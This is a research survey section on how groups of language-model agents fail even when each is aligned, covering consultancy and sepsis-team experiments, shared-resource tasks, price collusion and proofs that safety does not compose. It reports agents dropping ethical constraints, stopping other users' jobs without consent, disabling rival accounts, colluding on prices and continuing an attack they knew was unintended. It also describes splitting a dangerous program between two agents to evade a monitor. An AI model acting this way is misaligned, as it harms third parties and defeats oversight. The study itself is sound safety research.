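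## Aligned agents in groups: how far the game-theory results carry over

Unlike most of the agents in the earlier sections, deployed language models usually aren't playing to win. Developers train each model to be helpful and harmless, and companies then assign several copies to one job or give each customer a separate copy. Several experiments in 2026 found that groups of agents can behave worse than one agent working alone, even though agents trained this way should have less reason to do damage than poker players do. Game theory predicts only some of the causes.

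### A consultancy staffed by one model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared a single model with a team of agents running on the same model. The agents in a team had different roles but one shared goal. In each of the 12 tasks, harmful choices could produce better business results. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a business proposal, in situations where US federal agencies had taken action against real companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built a program to recommend news articles or to choose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

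With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Another language model graded the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. With refusals excluded, the gap was 2.27 points. In a blinded check of 74 proposals, human raters gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

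The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles objected, but colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

### Nobody checks the whole system

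*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause, mainly using the two software tasks. In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. It can't do both, because the budget covers treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients and 28 have sepsis. The agents therefore have to decide how much safety to give up.

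Each team had a project manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who couldn't message each other. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on its own, or in one kind of team, were therefore poor predictors of how another team would behave.

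Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people who would act alone fail to act in a group. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each difference in safety these three behaviours could explain. The figures below are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models:

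| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work, and it set out what the program had to achieve. The document barely changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Telling *every* coder that they were responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

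This is good evidence that naming a lead helps on this task, but the evidence for why it helps is weaker. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. An attempted fix is also so close to a safer result that it's bound to explain much of the difference. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

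### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in these teams worked for one client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models. In another, four programmers each wanted a change accepted into shared code before a deadline. The third was a fully booked clinic where urgent patients needed appointments, and in the last, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. The researchers compared a *coordinator*, one agent serving everybody, with a team of separate agents that could exchange messages:

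| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator, team | Sonnet 5: coordinator, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| Clinic | Patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |

In the meal and trip tasks, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

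These are general-sum games, because the users want different things but could all gain from a sensible compromise. But much of the damage had little to do with conflict. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The personal assistants almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in its context when ordering in only 47–67% of cases, partly because agents ordered before reading their messages.

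Other behaviour looks more like a contest. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did.

Direct conflict can also escalate. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning the others. According to the trade-press report *When AI Agents Clash*, the agents took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and responded with measures such as disabling rival accounts. Their instructions made conflict unavoidable, but it might have stayed milder if the agents had guessed correctly what the others were doing.

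### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also cooperate when they should compete. In *Cournot competition*, a standard market model, rival firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which language models acting as the firms learned to divide the market between them and keep profits above the competitive level, without being told to collude.

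When two firms both cut output, buyers can lose more than the firms gain. Suppose two firms produce grain at no cost, and the price per tonne is $12 minus $1 for every tonne they produce in total. At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each produces 4 tonnes, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If each produces only 3 tonnes, the price is $6 and each earns $18. The firms gain $4 in total, but buyers lose $14. Buyers pay $12 more for the 6 tonnes they still buy and lose $2 of benefit from the 2 tonnes they no longer buy.

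In a single round, a firm could earn $20.25 by producing 4.5 tonnes while its rival kept to 3. But if the rival then went back to 4 tonnes for good, the firm would earn $16 instead of $18 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above about 53%, the firm does better to keep producing 3 tonnes, and neither firm has to send a message or make a promise.

This is the same kind of behaviour that lets tit-for-tat players escape the prisoner's dilemma. Training agents to cooperate with each other can therefore make markets worse for buyers, who aren't players in the game. This can happen even if every agent serves its owner faithfully.

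### Proofs that safety does not compose

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to do something forbidden and still be able to do it together. In the counterexample, two capabilities together make the forbidden action possible, and each agent has only one of them. In an office, for example, one agent might be able to read confidential files and another to send email outside the company.

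As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics isn't new, and security researchers have studied combinations of permissions for decades. The theorem does imply that checking each agent's permissions separately isn't enough. In this model, the solution is to pool all the agents' capabilities and calculate what the pool makes possible, which a computer can do quickly. Of the 900 recorded multi-tool tasks that Spera examined, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once, but most of these steps may have been harmless. The theorem also concerns only what agents *can* do, and a well-trained agent with access to the files might refuse to pass them on.

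*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) instead considers what agents do. In its counterexample, agent αᵢ sends the number i and stops. Agent βⱼ runs a dangerous program if it receives the number j, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, because αᵢ never runs anything and βⱼ never receives a message, but together they are dangerous exactly when i = j.

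No list of approved agents can separate all the safe pairs from the dangerous ones. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, all four would have to be on the list. But then α₁ and β₁ would both be approved, even though that pair is dangerous.

This is a strong objection to testing agents in isolation, but a weaker one to tests that cover every message an agent could receive. A tester could send β every possible number, find the dangerous one and reject β. An agent that never runs a dangerous program, whatever messages it receives, keeps that property in any group. It resembles the defender in the red-teaming theorem, which answers every prompt safely. However, the tester would also reject some agents that would have been harmless with their actual partners.

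Franco and Gershenson get around this stricter test by splitting the dangerous program between two agents. One scrambles the input, and the other unscrambles it and then does what the dangerous program would have done. Neither agent behaves exactly like the original program, so a monitor that checks only for that exact behaviour approves both. The result relies on a very narrow definition of danger, since a sensible reviewer would still object to the second agent. But some harmful tasks do split into parts that are harmless by themselves, such as the two pieces of information that two people request separately. A monitor that sees every agent's messages might catch this, but the agents may belong to different companies.

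They also prove that if memory, messages and running time are all limited, a whole group can always be checked in principle, though the check may take far too long.

Individually safe agents can still form a safe group if designers plan for it. *VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) uses *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which has three conditions. Each agent must obey its own safety rules as long as the messages it receives meet an agreed standard. Agents that obey their rules must send only messages that meet this standard. Together, the rules must be enough to make the group safe. If these conditions hold, and the agents start out safely and act in synchronised rounds, every round will be safe. The third condition is the hardest to satisfy for open-ended work, because someone has to list in advance everything that could make the group unsafe.

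### Strategic and organisational causes

None of these proofs uses payoffs, so they apply even to agents that share a goal. The experiments also mix two kinds of failure. A failure is *strategic* if each agent's action makes sense given its own goal and what it expects the others to do. It is *organisational* if an agent could have served its own goal better whatever the others did, but lacked the information or authority to do so, or was not in the habit of acting.

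| Failure | Kind | What helped, if anything |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained agents follow clashing conventions | Strategic | Other-play, or staying close to human play |
| Sellers keep prices high | Strategic | Enforcement from outside |
| Agents with incompatible tasks obstruct each other | Strategic | No remedy reported |
| A team splits up a job and drops an ethical constraint | Organisational | A safety document and a safety lead |
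| Nobody tests the complete program | Organisational | A safety lead |
| An agent places an order before reading its messages | Organisational | Software that blocks the order until it has |

Game theory predicts only the strategic failures. These include alliances, whose members gain by leaving someone out. The consultants who stopped emailing a colleague with ethical objections also left someone out, but their failure wasn't strategic, because they had no separate payoff to win at the colleague's expense.

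Diffusion of responsibility is a harder case, because game theory has its own version of it, the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player has to bear a cost for everyone's benefit. Suppose a safe program is worth 10 to each of n agents, and checking it costs the agent that does so 1. A single agent will always check. In a larger group, there is an equilibrium in which every agent checks with the same probability, and the chance that nobody checks is:

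(1/10)^(n/(n − 1))

The probability that no agent checks is 1% for two agents and about 7% for eight, and it never exceeds 10%, the ratio of the cost of checking to the benefit. This effect could explain a very large safety gap only if the cost were a large fraction of the benefit.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, all the agents shared one goal, and the task did not penalize individual coders for running a test. A coder who loses nothing by checking has no game-theoretic reason to skip it, whatever the others do. Training may have created something like a penalty, though. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that models learn to follow instructions closely, and that exceeding an assigned task can itself be unsafe. The success of a safety lead doesn't settle why coders skipped tests, because naming one volunteer would also solve a volunteer's dilemma.

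A real incident, an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, also fits an organisational explanation. According to an investigation by the evaluator METR, quoted in Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026), some agents recognised that the attack was not what their developers intended but carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm of agents.

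The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. Clear instructions can be enough to fix an organisational failure. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from any caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In a market, by contrast, each seller gains by ignoring an instruction not to collude. Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which such instructions could fail under financial pressure, while external, enforced rules reduced the harm.

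### How language models differ from game-playing agents

Language models are first trained on human text, so they already share the kind of conventions that human-anchored training preserves in games. In the meal and trip tasks, the agents could read each other's messages but acted too early. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes but blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without the block.

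Many groups also consist of copies of one model, which tend to act alike. This helps when they all have to make the same choice, but it hurts when they need to divide up the work, and it makes them poor at catching each other's mistakes. Being copies also doesn't give them a common goal. The three copies that fought over a programming language differed only in their instructions.

Developers can also train a language model to accept a lower payoff, which standard self-play agents learn to do only if it increases their later payoff. In the tests with shared code, the teams often merged less valuable changes first. When Paliskara and colleagues told Opus 5's agents the release manager's priorities, the agents did about as well as a team with a lead, and both beat the coordinator. Sonnet 5's agents did so too once they were also told to drop the last change, which left one user with nothing.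 An agent that pursued only its own user's interests would have kept trying to get that user's change merged.

However, restraint has drawbacks. When agents shared a computing budget, episodes in which they interfered with other users' jobs usually produced more total value than episodes of the same scenario without interference. Agents that give way can also lose heavily to agents that don't, as the cooperative negotiators did against greedy ones in Trust-and-Split. Experiments with teams built from a single well-behaved model do not test this danger.

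### Better models, better structures or better institutions

Some evidence supports the optimistic view that aligning each model properly is most of what is needed to make groups of them behave well. Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with a newer model, Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' ethics deficit fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. The single agents' scores hardly changed, so the improvement was specific to teams.

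The improvement was real but did not carry over reliably to other settings. In the news task, the deficit stayed at 0.142. Srinivasan and colleagues then found large gaps on the sepsis task with models newer than Opus 4.5, in teams with a different structure.

A small gap between how a model scores alone and in a team doesn't always mean the model behaves well. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT models, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings. The grader was based on Claude's constitution, which OpenAI's models weren't trained to follow, but a grader based on OpenAI's own published rules gave similar results.

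Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue the opposite, that what matters is who hears from whom and in what order. They had four agents, including a regulator and a risk manager, take turns discussing 5,760 made-up credit applications, and tried all 24 possible speaking orders. With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending only on the order. When the agents voted separately and a judge combined their votes, the order no longer mattered. However, a small model acting as judge approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with poor credit.

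These results show that structure can matter a great deal, but they don't show that it matters more than the model. With a larger model as judge, approvals ranged from 75% for applicants with poor credit to 90% for those with good credit. The paper also puts the effect of order in large models at 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another. Its evidence that large models copy the first speaker is that they agreed over 99.9% of the time, but copies of one model might agree that often without seeing each other's answers. Shen and colleagues tried 90 different consultancies with up to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure.

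Großmann argues that even well-aligned systems can cause harm through competition and feedback between AI systems, people and institutions, so society also needs political and institutional controls. The argument relies mainly on other people's research, but several experiments support parts of it. Safety leads and enforced rules helped in groups of language models, just as binding contracts helped game-playing agents keep their alliances. But in the meal and trip tasks, letting only a lead place the order worked no better than a plain rerun, because the lead could still order before reading its messages.

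Most of these remedies also need somebody in charge. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, and a booking site can make agents read their messages. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents from different owners meet in a market or a public code repository, there may be nobody to appoint a lead. Anthropic adds that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, which may not hold when most interactions are between agents.
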